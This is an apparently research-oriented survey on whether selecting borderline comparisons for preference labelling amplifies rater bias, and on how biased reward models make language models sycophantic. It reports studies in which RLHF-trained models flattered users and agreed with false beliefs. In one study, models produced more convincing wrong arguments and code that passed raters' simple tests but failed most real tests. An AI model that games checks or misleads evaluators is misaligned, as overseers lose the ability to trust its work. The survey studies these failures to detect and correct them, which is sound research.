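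Uy used three public two-class datasets, containing 569 breast tumours, 1,372 banknotes and 19,020 events from the MAGIC gamma-ray telescope. Uy started a simple classifier with 20 correct labels and added 100 more, five at a time, either for random cases or for those where the classifier's prediction was closest to 50%. Uy repeated every run on 100 random splits of the data.

The added errors were either uniform noise, with every label equally likely to be wrong, or difficulty-dependent noise, with errors more likely on examples that a separate model had estimated to be harder. The average error rate over the dataset was the same in both cases. For example, if that rate is 10% and the average difficulty is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, difficulty-dependent noise gives the easiest examples a 1% chance of a wrong label and the hardest a 31% chance.

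With correct labels, choosing uncertain examples raised the balanced accuracy of Uy's classifier by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over the run. (Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight.) On the tumour data, this advantage was 0.8 to 1.3 points smaller under difficulty-dependent noise than under uniform noise at six of the eight noise levels. On the other two datasets, the type of noise made no reliable difference. The average advantage was never negative on any dataset, even when 30% of labels were wrong.

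To test whether the location of wrong labels mattered, Uy raised the uniform noise until the uncertainty rule collected about as many wrong labels as it had under difficulty-dependent noise. If it did, errors near the boundary should still have done more harm. Uy found no reliable sign of this on any dataset, and on the telescope data these errors did less harm at two noise levels, by 1.4 and 1.9 points. The extra loss on the tumour data may therefore have come from the number of wrong labels, though the counts matched only on average and only at the end of the run.

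These simulated errors were random, and no example had more than a 45% chance of a wrong label, so enough independent votes would have recovered the right answer. More votes might not do so when raters favour a certain style and two answers are almost equally good. Uy recommends repeated labelling or expert review for uncertain examples, but only expert review would help against a bias that raters share. The experiment is fairly reassuring about noisy hard cases, but it does not cover hard cases that mislead most raters.

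On the telescope data with correct labels, the uncertainty rule raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points. But when the classifier could mistake at most 10% of background events for gamma rays, it detected 9.2 points fewer of the real ones. The classifier had improved at one cut-off but ranked events less well, which balanced accuracy alone would not have shown. Reward models are used to rank answers, so a developer who selects near-ties should check for the same problem.

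### Choosing comparisons for biased AI judges

Du and colleagues, who showed algebraically how selection can unbalance an evaluator's errors, also designed a selection rule to reduce this imbalance, called nuisance-adjusted optimal design. It treats an AI judge's preference as the score gap that people would report plus a deviation specific to that judge. The deviation works like the style bonus, except that the method learns its form from past data.

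A judge's label can be evidence about either part. Suppose the better answer in every selected pair is also the longer one, by the same amount each time. A judge who prefers it may be responding to quality or to length, and more labels of the same kind will never reveal which. With one feature for quality and one for the judge's bias, the information left about quality is

A − C² / D

where A is the information about quality if there were no bias to estimate, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how far the two overlap.

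Suppose the answers in each pair differ by one unit in quality and one in length, and p is 0.5. If the better answer is always longer, A, C and D are all 0.25 per label, and nothing is left after the bias adjustment. If the better answer is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, the contributions to C cancel and the full 0.25 remains. The bias-adjusted rule therefore ranks the mixed set higher. It also gives more weight to the scoring errors that would change the trained model's behaviour most.

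In a simulation where people were evenly split and the judge chose the first answer 60% of the time, ignoring the judge's bias made the loss about 39 times as high as modelling it correctly. But when the model of the bias was flexible enough to explain any pattern of verdicts, the judge's labels added nothing to the human labels.

The main test used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with verdicts from human voters and 17 AI judges, including versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. Each run used 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and the selection rules determined only which comparisons the judge labelled. Du and colleagues measured regret, defined as τ times the KL divergence between the behaviour implied by the fitted scores and the behaviour implied by a reference model fitted to a separate set of human votes.

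| Source of new labels | Regret (thousandths) | Human votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.8% |
| Human labels, plus judge labels on highest-entropy pairs | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Human labels, plus judge labels on random pairs | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Human labels, plus judge labels on a D-optimal set | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Human labels, plus judge labels on a bias-adjusted set | 1.99 | 58.3% |

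Entropy selection had almost three times the regret of random selection and did worse than adding no labels. The human-only result suggests a cause other than hard cases amplifying the judges' bias. Those labels came from the same population of voters as the reference model, so judge bias cannot explain their regret of 18.25. The starting model used 128 earlier comparisons, but the updated models used those only as a starting point and took their estimates from the new labels. The human-only version sometimes had just 32 new labels, few enough for random error to be large.

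The entropy rule probably also selected pairs that provided too little information, because its near-ties include pairs whose answers barely differ on the fitted features. Its results varied widely across splits of the data.

Every method in the table also applied the same correction for judge bias after collecting its labels, so the test shows which comparisons work best with that correction. A developer who trained on the judges' raw labels might see a different ranking.

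D-optimal selection ignores the judges' bias but still halved regret relative to random selection, so choosing informative comparisons can help even when judges are biased. The bias-adjusted rule cut regret by a further 19%, and its regret was 29% lower than that of the same rule without the adjustment. Its lead over D-optimal selection disappeared at the two largest budget combinations. Its advantage over the unadjusted version was greatest for three judges whose bias was especially hard to separate from human preferences. The choice of rule made little difference to predicting individual votes, where the bias-adjusted rule's advantage over random selection could be due to chance.

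The adjustment also needs data that isn't counted in the budget. Du and colleagues learned the form of each judge's bias from 8,575 comparisons that both people and the judge had labelled. In a simulation, the bias-adjusted rule did worse than the unadjusted version when there were at most half as many past comparisons as new judge labels, and better when there were twice as many.

In this experiment, Chatbot Arena votes are treated as the right answer, including any bias the voters share. The same method could in principle correct human raters if expert judgments replaced those votes.

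### When random choice is hard to beat

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested ways of selecting answer pairs during a language model's training. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, an AI evaluator compared pairs of them, and the model learned from the verdicts by direct preference optimisation. One version drew the pairs at random. The other first chose the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted score gap.

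Selecting hard cases gave no consistent advantage. The table shows how often the trained model beat its starting version on harmlessness prompts, with GPT-5 mini as the evaluator.

| Model in training | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

The two methods scored within five points of each other when the evaluator was Skywork, a strong open reward model. Selection took about 20 times as long per round. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough that it can learn most of what it needs from a random sample of them.

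Selection did seem to protect a fragile model. When Gemma 2B trained on verdicts from two weaker reward models, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 points with random pairs and hardly changed with selected ones. Each average covers only three runs, and the large variation between runs suggests that a few collapsed.

This is weak evidence about borderline cases, because the rule paired uncertain prompts with clear-cut comparisons. Melikidze and colleagues compared more rules, including some that tend to produce close comparisons. They had 30 open models answer each prompt, used each rule to pick two of the answers, and asked an AI judge to rate them. The table shows how much a language model improved, in percentage points, after training on the resulting comparisons.

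| Pair selected | Average of four tests | Grade-school maths | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +2.4 | +7.7 |
| Most uncertain winner | +1.6 | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | +2.3 | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| Likely good answer against likely bad one | +12.7 | +5.5 | +25.9 |

Both the uncertainty rule and the rule that paired two promising answers did worse than random choice. Melikidze and colleagues found that rules that pair promising answers did find good ones, but that the model learned little from comparing two good answers. When the predicted gap between the answers was large, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons were more useful than 60,000 random ones.

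Large gaps in quality between answers have a second advantage. If raters favor a style by a fixed amount, that bias reverses fewer labels when one answer is clearly better. The advantage shrinks if the reward model that predicts the gaps shares the bias, because some of the large gaps it predicts will then be differences in style.

The harm from uncertain pairs also depended on what the developer was training. Reward models trained on the most uncertain pairs and those trained on random pairs differed by 1.9 points, just inside the study's margin for chance. Random pairs also did much better than uncertain ones with two other methods that train the language model directly, but only when there were many pairs. Training a language model directly on uncertain pairs may be a bigger problem than using them to fit a reward model.

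All these labels came from AI. The only experiment here that used rules to choose comparisons for humans to label is in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, which compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks. Each method was allowed 60 comparisons after a small initial set. The main selection rule was information gain, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Like ensemble disagreement, it is zero when every plausible model predicts 50%.

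With simulated labels containing roughly 5–15% random errors, selecting by information gain clearly beat selecting at random for three of the five methods. Selecting by entropy or disagreement gave the two best methods no advantage, and entropy was the weakest of the three rules overall. With labels from a real crowd, selection no longer helped any method, although it had helped despite a moderate rate of random errors in the simulations.

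The paper's explanation is that members of the crowd wanted different things, which a reward model built for a single annotator cannot represent. A shared bias is a less obvious cause, because a reward model should easily learn a consistent preference, unless that preference depended on something missing from the model's input.

Asghari and colleagues' tenfold reduction in labels, measured with simulated raters, is still the strongest result in favour of selection for a language model. The crowd experiment does not contradict this result, because it was much smaller and studied movement rather than text.

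### Leaving the hardest pairs out

If hard pairs carry the most biased labels, removing them from the training data should improve the resulting model. Gao and colleagues removed the comparisons whose labels their held-out models predicted worst, then trained on the rest from easiest to hardest. The raw and length-adjusted rows below show how often an AI judge on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's.

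| | Mistral 7B, all pairs | Mistral 7B, easiest half | Llama 3 8B, all pairs | Llama 3 8B, easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Length-adjusted win rate | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Grade-school maths | 30.4% | 14.5% | 54.8% | 48.8% |

The win rate improved substantially, and presenting the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as sorting them. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving the hard pairs out.

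Wrong labels do not seem to be the main explanation. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. Gao and colleagues also tried reversing only the labels that conflicted with a strong reward model's scores, but Mistral's raw win rate rose only from 12.5% to 13.1%. This second test would miss any bias that the reward model shared with the original labels.

Experiments with three sizes of Qwen 2.5 provide better evidence that bad labels aren't the whole problem. The smallest model, with three billion parameters, did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, while the largest, with 14 billion, did best on the easiest 81%. A wrong label is wrong for a model of any size, so if bad labels were the whole problem, we wouldn't expect a larger model to benefit from more of the hard pairs. Difficulty also depended on the model. A seven-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when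 a three-billion-parameter model ranked the pairs for it than when it used its own ranking.

A larger model may also be better at learning the evaluators' habits, including the biased ones, which would raise its score on a benchmark whose judge has the same habits. Gao and colleagues' results can't distinguish this effect from a better grasp of difficult material.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang and colleagues defend training on hard pairs, meaning pairs of answers with similar ratings. They agree that direct preference optimisation can work poorly on these pairs, so they propose using it only for clearer pairs and training the model to imitate the preferred answer in hard ones.

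The two papers are compatible because they can select different comparisons. Suppose an evaluator who usually prefers long answers rates a long answer 8.1 and a short one 8.0. Pang and colleagues would call the pair difficult because the ratings are nearly tied. Gao and colleagues would call it easy and keep it, because a model that has learned the preference for length will easily predict the verdict. Training a model to imitate the preferred answer would not remove the bias either, since the model would learn to write the longer answer.

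### Whether the scores share the bias

If the evaluator that scores a trained model has the same bias as the evaluator that labelled its training data, amplifying that bias will look like an improvement. Uy avoids this problem because the simulation started from fixed labels that the trained classifier had to predict. The language-model experiments are more vulnerable to it.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer answers. Dropping hard pairs improves Mistral's score by 16.4 points and Llama's by 9.8, but these gains fall to 12.0 and 6.7 after adjusting for length. The adjustment raises the scores of the models trained on all pairs and lowers the scores of those trained on the easiest half, as we'd expect if dropping hard pairs made the answers longer.

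This may have happened because discarding high-loss pairs removes many pairs in which the shorter answer won, a risk described earlier. Gao and colleagues suspect a bias in the data but did not trace the effect to the discarded pairs, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Length probably does not explain the whole improvement. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a style bonus of half a point would raise a win rate of 12.5% to about 19%, well below the 28.9% that Mistral reached. The gains are also substantial after adjusting for length, though they may still include effects of tone or formatting.

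The maths scores, which depend on an answer key, fell instead, Mistral's by more than half. Gao and colleagues say this happened because the discarded pairs included much of the mathematics and because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test did not accept. Keeping the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%. A developer who looked only at win rates would have missed a real loss, although part of it was due to the format of the answers.

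Melikidze and colleagues have firmer evidence of a real gain. Choosing a likely good answer and a likely bad one raised the maths score by 3.1 points more than random choice did, and an AI judge's preference for a certain style could not have produced that difference. Still, more than half of this method's lead over random choice on the four-test average came from AlpacaEval 2, which an AI judge scores.

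The largest average gain in that study, 13.7 points, came from a method that used no evaluator. It always paired an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model of the same family and assumed the large model's answer was better. The method gained 31.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, but a reward model trained on the same pairs did far worse than one trained on random pairs. A high win rate is therefore poor evidence that a set of comparisons reflects what evaluators want.

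The scores can also fail completely. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma 2B's answers initially averaged 206 characters. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. The reward model evidently favored empty answers on prompts that called for a harmless reply, so these scores cannot show which selection rule is better.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

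None of these studies fully tests whether human raters' systematic errors concentrate in borderline cases. Sharma and colleagues did not train separate models on hard and random batches of labels. JudgmentBench did not use a selection rule to choose the documents for its lawyers. Google DeepMind's fact-checking study did not test whether raters favoured length or confidence, and the control-task experiment did not measure whether the crowd was biased.

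In a direct test, the same raters would label two batches from one pool, one selected for small margins and the other chosen at random. Researchers would train a reward model on each batch, then test both models on pairs edited so that the worse answer, rather than the better one, was longer or more confident. Experts would decide which answer was better. If the model trained on the selected batch gave more weight to length or confidence, selection would have amplified the bias.

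Such a test need not be very large. Suppose a reward model already scores quality correctly and only has to learn the style bonus. Given the information per label calculated earlier, 2,000 labels on tied pairs and 2,000 on pairs with a 3-point lead would be enough to measure the difference between the two bonuses to within about 0.2 points. That is precise enough to detect a doubling like the one in the earlier example, where selection raised the bonus from 0.44 to 0.88.

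At Lambert's prices, those 4,000 labels would cost from about $4,000 to somewhat more than $40,000, not including the experts' pay. The real margin of error would be wider, because verdicts from the same rater resemble each other and a real reward model has to learn more than a single bonus. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with several selection rules, since the existing experiments give little reason to expect the same result from each rule.

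## How biased labels become biased behaviour

A bias in the reward model reaches users only if the language model learns to act on it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out when this happens for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They first calculate how training against a finished reward model changes the language model's answers, then ask which of the raters' choices could have made the reward model favour agreement.

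### From a score gap to a change in behaviour

The formula for ideal training reweights each answer by e^(score/τ), so call that number the answer's weight. Shapira and colleagues prove that, on any prompt, training changes the model's rate of agreement by exactly

change = covariance of agreement and weight / average weight

Both quantities refer to the answers the model would have written before training. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than other answers and negative if they tend to have smaller weights.

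If every answer either agrees with the user or corrects them, the formula becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / M

where p is the model's initial chance of agreeing, M₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers, M₀ is the average weight of correcting answers, and M is the average weight of all answers. Agreement becomes more common if M₁ is larger than M₀ and less common if it is smaller.

Answers with a higher average score can have a lower average weight, because weights grow exponentially with score and a few very high scores can dominate the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average score, 1 against 0.15. With p at 0.5 and τ at 1, training raises agreement from 50% to 58%. With τ at 0.5, the few corrections that score 3 dominate, and agreement falls to 26%. Similarly, a reward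 model that scores corrections higher on average may still increase agreement if a few agreeing answers score extremely well.

### Why undecided prompts move most

The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the model is as likely to agree as to correct. To see its effect, suppose every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction.

| Initial chance of agreeing | After training, τ = 1 | After training, τ = 0.2 |
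|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| 2% | 5.3% | 75.2% |

With τ at 1, the weights are 2.72 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections. On the undecided prompt, M is 1.86 and the change is 0.25 × 1.72 / 1.86, or 23 percentage points. On the other prompt, M is 1.03 and the change is 0.0196 × 1.72 / 1.03, or about 3 points. The change is seven times as large on the undecided prompt, although the score gap is the same.

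Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect almost disappears when the model is confident in its own knowledge. This conclusion holds only while the KL penalty is fairly heavy, because M also depends on p. With τ at 0.2, the prompt that started at 2% moves 73 points, while the undecided prompt moves 49 because it can't rise above 100%. For a fixed score gap, the prompt that moves furthest starts at 38% when τ is 1 and at 8% when τ is 0.2.

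Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 2.7 for both prompts when τ is 1, and by 148 when τ is 0.2. A given bias therefore changes the most answers on undecided prompts, but it is no stronger there.

These formulas don't depend on how the developer chose cases for labelling. In them, p is the language model's chance of agreeing, whereas most selection rules use the reward model's chance of picking answer A. A language model may agree with a false claim half the time while its reward model confidently prefers the correction. Training would then greatly reduce the chance of agreeing, from 50% to 27% if corrections score one point higher and τ is 1.

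To isolate the effect of selection, we'd have to compare two reward models on the same prompts. In the earlier example of raters who rely more on style in hard cases, a random sample produced a bonus of 0.44 points and a selected batch produced 0.88. Suppose those figures were the two reward models' net preference for agreement, and τ is 1. On an undecided prompt, agreement would rise from 50% to 61% with the first reward model and to 71% with the second, so selection would account for only the last 10 points. On a prompt where agreement started at 2%, it would rise to 3.1% with the first and 4.7% with the second.

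### Which comparisons create the gap

Only a comparison between an agreeing answer and a correction can show whether raters prefer agreement, or create a score gap between the two groups. A comparison within either group can still show which answer is clearer.

Shapira and colleagues therefore measure raters' bias only on mixed pairs. They convert the chance that raters pick the agreeing answer into a difference on the Bradley-Terry scale and average over these pairs. If raters pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every mixed pair, the result is about half a point. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' preferences, this number equals the average score gap that a reward model would learn from unlimited labels.

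The share of mixed pairs that agreement wins can give the wrong sign for the reward model's bias. Suppose the agreeing answer has a 60% chance of winning in nine mixed pairs out of ten, and a 1% chance in the tenth, where it is absurd. Agreement then wins 54% of the time overall, but its average on the Bradley-Terry scale is −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours corrections.

When the formula fits badly, the reward model's gap can differ from the raters' bias, but Shapira and colleagues put a limit on how far it can fall short. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are wrong by 2 percentage points on average, the gap is at most 0.22 points below the raters' bias. If the raters' bias towards agreement were 0.5 points, the reward model would therefore still favour agreement by at least 0.28 points.

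The paper gives two reasons why raters might favour agreement, a tendency that Sharma and colleagues had already found in preference data. Raters may like answers that seem supportive, or they may share the user's mistake and pick the answer that matches their own belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture from the second reason that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, but they did not test this. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own questions, is consistent with the conjecture.

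### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in real reward models using factual questions to which Sharma and colleagues had added a user's opinion. In some, the user suggests an answer but says they are unsure. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks, "Are you sure?"

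For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate and to correct any mistake. Three public reward models then scored the answers. The models had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and all had learned from human comparisons.

On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, agreeing answers scored higher on average than corrections. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model, and about the same for all three reward models, regardless of size. On the other 60–70% of prompts, training against these reward models should make agreement less common, at least under a heavy KL penalty. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also concludes from the paper that RLHF can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the bias in the comparisons.

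The 30–40% figure probably isn't a clean measure of a preference for agreement. The instructions also changed the style of the answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or enthusiasm. A few prompts contained no false belief, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. A prompt also counts in full however small its gap is. The instructions forced half the answers to agree, so the measurement leaves out p, and the model may almost never agree on its own on some of these prompts.

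The researchers then used best-of-N sampling to test whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts into those where the reward model favoured agreement and those where it favoured correction. A different language model wrote the answers, this time without special instructions. As N, the number of answers per prompt, increased, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the first set of prompts and less sycophantic on the second.

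This result follows partly from the method, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. But it shows that a gap measured on forced answers from one model can predict which way another model's ordinary answers will move. A version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it, although this is only one pair of models.

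Best-of-N sampling has much the same effect on confident and undecided prompts as the KL formula. In the extreme case where the reward model scores every agreeing answer above every correction, an agreeing answer is selected whenever the N answers include one. With N at 4, agreement rises from 50% to 94% on the undecided prompt, but from 2% to only 8% on the confident one. With N at 64, agreement on the confident prompt reaches 73%.

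Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. The developer subtracts a penalty of τ × log(M₁/M₀) from the score of every agreeing answer, unless M₁ is smaller than M₀, in which case there is no penalty. If agreeing answers all score one point higher than the others, the penalty is one point. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also does not reduce the starting model's sycophancy.

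### Models yield more when they are unsure

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how uncertainty affects agreement in finished models. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-5.4, the same multiple-choice questions 50 or 100 times each. A model counted as certain if it gave the same answer every time. They then suggested a random wrong answer and recorded how often the model switched to it.

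| Subject | Seven models, when certain | Seven models, when unsure | GPT-5.4, when certain | GPT-5.4, when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

In all four subjects, models switched more often on average when they were unsure. The difference varied widely between models. On economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when it was sure and 77% when it was unsure, while Olmo 3.1 32B's rate hardly changed on medical treatment or business.

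The factor p × (1 − p) would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that RLHF caused it. Guo and colleagues tested only models that had already been trained, so they could not measure how training had changed them. They attribute switching by models that are certain of their answers to RLHF, and the extra switching by unsure models to gaps in knowledge. But if Shapira and colleagues are right, RLHF should change more answers where a model is undecided, so it could also cause some of the extra switching.

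Models that gave the same answer 100 times also complicate the theory, because they still yielded to a user 10–29% of the time on average. A developer who used the consistency of a model's answers to find the prompts at risk would miss these cases.

Models may also agree with users for reasons unrelated to flattering raters. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also revise their answers towards positions from sources other than the user. When the user and an outside source gave different wrong answers, the models gave the source's answer more often. Some apparent sycophancy may therefore be a general tendency to adopt claims in the prompt. Biased raters could strengthen that tendency even if they didn't create it.

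### Training that made mistakes harder to catch

Raters' biases could also teach a model to defend wrong answers more convincingly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two small, older models: Llama 2 7B for questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming.

They trained the question-answering model once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of arguments on the same kind of task, and once with a reward model that had learned from general Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

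Human raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the passages, 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes per answer. For programming, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. Their pay depended partly on whether they were right.

| | Passages, task-specific reward model | Passages, general reward model | Programming |
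|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained, the raters approved more of its answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the raters weren't accepting more mistakes just because there were more of them. They also tried as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the passages in both conditions and spending slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

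The raters' comments suggest that before training, the model often defended wrong answers with irrelevant quotations or contradicted itself, and that after training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. One such program passed all of the rater's tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's clearer attempt passed 58% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

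Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused most of the effect.

Researchers dispute how far the result applies to normal RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, blame much of it on serious bugs in the code. The reward models scored arguments about a passage without seeing the passage. The language model saw so little of the passage that nearly nine in ten questions could not be answered from the text provided. When the critics supplied full passages and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from about 50% to about 70%.

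Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and used no human raters. Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The critics respond that the paper never mentioned this and presented its setup as standard practice.

The two results are consistent if they differ mainly in whether the evaluator can check the answer. A reward model without access to the passage can't detect whether an argument is true, so it can reward only how convincing the argument sounds. Raters are in a similar position when a claim would take hours to verify. Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore probably a better guide to the hardest cases than to RLHF as a whole. Their results should worry a developer more if the selection rule mainly picks cases that raters can't check, while the critics' results are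 more relevant if raters can settle most of the selected cases by looking something up.

### When the trained model writes the next comparisons

If a trained model is better at defending its mistakes, raters who label its answers for the next round will presumably accept more wrong answers, and the next reward model will learn from those verdicts. This loop is an inference, because Wen and colleagues trained each model once and did not use the raters' new verdicts for another round.

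The formulas above suggest how such a loop could develop. If a model writes two answers to the same prompt independently, they form a mixed pair with probability 2 × p × (1 − p). Suppose the model starts with a 2% chance of agreeing, raters' bias gives agreement a one-point lead in every round, τ is 1, and the developer measures the KL penalty from the previous round's model.

| Rounds of training | Chance of agreeing | Share of mixed pairs |
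|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 13.1% | 22.8% |
| 3 | 29.1% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 52.7% | 49.9% |

At first, raters rarely see a mixed pair, in which one response agrees and the other does not, so their preference for agreement could affect few labels. After four rounds, half of the pairs are mixed, although the raters have not changed. After eight rounds, the model agrees 98% of the time and only 3% of pairs are mixed, so even unbiased raters would have few chances to correct the model by choosing a response that does not agree.

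The growth depends on the developer moving the reference point each round. If the penalty always refers to the original model and the score gap stays at one point, agreement remains at 5.3% after any number of rounds. A loop under that rule would require the score gap to grow. Wen and colleagues' results suggest one way it could, since raters became easier to mislead as the model changed.

The loop doesn't require hard-case selection, because randomly chosen comparisons would also come from the trained model. Selection could speed it up by choosing mixed pairs more often than chance. An ensemble might select these pairs more often early on, while its members still disagree about whether agreement deserves a higher score. The reward model would then learn the bias from fewer labels, but would not necessarily end up more biased.

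### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

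A modest change in how signals are weighted can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main signal favours corrections by 0.6 points and user ratings favour agreement by 1 point. If user ratings have a weight of 20% and the main signal has the rest, corrections lead by 0.28 points overall. At 40%, agreement leads by 0.04. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights, but they show how a signal that is useful at a low weight could make training favour agreement at a higher one.

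The incident involved ordinary user feedback, so it is not evidence about selecting hard cases. Users chose which answers to rate, and they were rating replies to their own messages, where Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias. OpenAI also changed several things at once and did not report a test of the thumbs ratings alone.

The tests before release had the same weakness as the training signal. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

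## How hard cases can be used to find and correct rater bias

If raters give a constant bonus for style, it changes the most verdicts when two answers are nearly equal, so near-ties are a good place to look for it. Suppose raters add half a point for a confident tone, and a developer knows how often unbiased raters would pick each answer. The developer would need about 130 near-ties to have an 80% chance of detecting the bonus, but about 500 pairs if the plainer answer led by 3 points in each.

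The developer also needs reference labels for the same cases, since agreement among raters can't reveal a bias they share. The confident answer should be the better one in some pairs and the worse one in others.

UK AISI points out that the developers of a debate system can always find out which questions reach the human by observing what the trained debaters ask. A selection rule also produces a list of the cases it picked. A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure human error on questions with no known answers, and a reply suggested paying for more expertise and time, which will produce more accurate answers in some cases. Doing that for every label would cost too much, but a developer may be able to afford it for a sample.

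### An audit with trusted labels and a random control

The developer draws two batches from one pool of unlabelled comparisons, for example the 1,000 that the selection rule ranks as most borderline and another 1,000 at random. The batches are drawn before labelling because a rule that uses existing labels, such as high loss, would pick out labelling mistakes directly. Ordinary raters judge both batches under their usual conditions. Experts with more time then judge the same comparisons without knowing the raters' verdicts or which batch each comparison came from.

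For each comparison, the developer records how the answers differ in length, confidence and agreement with the user, then tests whether raters favour any of these features more than the experts do. The table shows three invented results for length. The bonus is how many more Bradley-Terry points raters add for the longer answer than the experts do.

| | Raters disagree with experts, borderline batch | Raters disagree with experts, random batch | Length bonus, borderline batch | Length bonus, random batch |
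|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 30% | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| The same bias everywhere | 30% | 15% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias concentrated in hard cases | 30% | 15% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The disagreement rates are identical in all three rows, but the developer should respond differently to each. If the error is random, more votes would fix it. If the bias is the same everywhere, choosing hard cases teaches it to the reward model sooner but does not make it larger in the end. If the bias is concentrated in hard cases, training on them can teach the reward model a larger bonus than training on random cases would.

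Without the random batch, the developer would see raters disagreeing with experts and favouring longer responses, but couldn't tell whether difficulty contributed.

The developer should compare the bonuses, not the gaps in percentage points, because the same bonus changes more verdicts near a tie. The control may need to be the larger batch. With one rater's verdict and one expert's verdict per pair, the margin of error on the bonus is about 0.2 points for 1,000 near-ties and about 0.4 points for 1,000 pairs in which one answer leads by 3 points, because verdicts on the latter contain less information about style.

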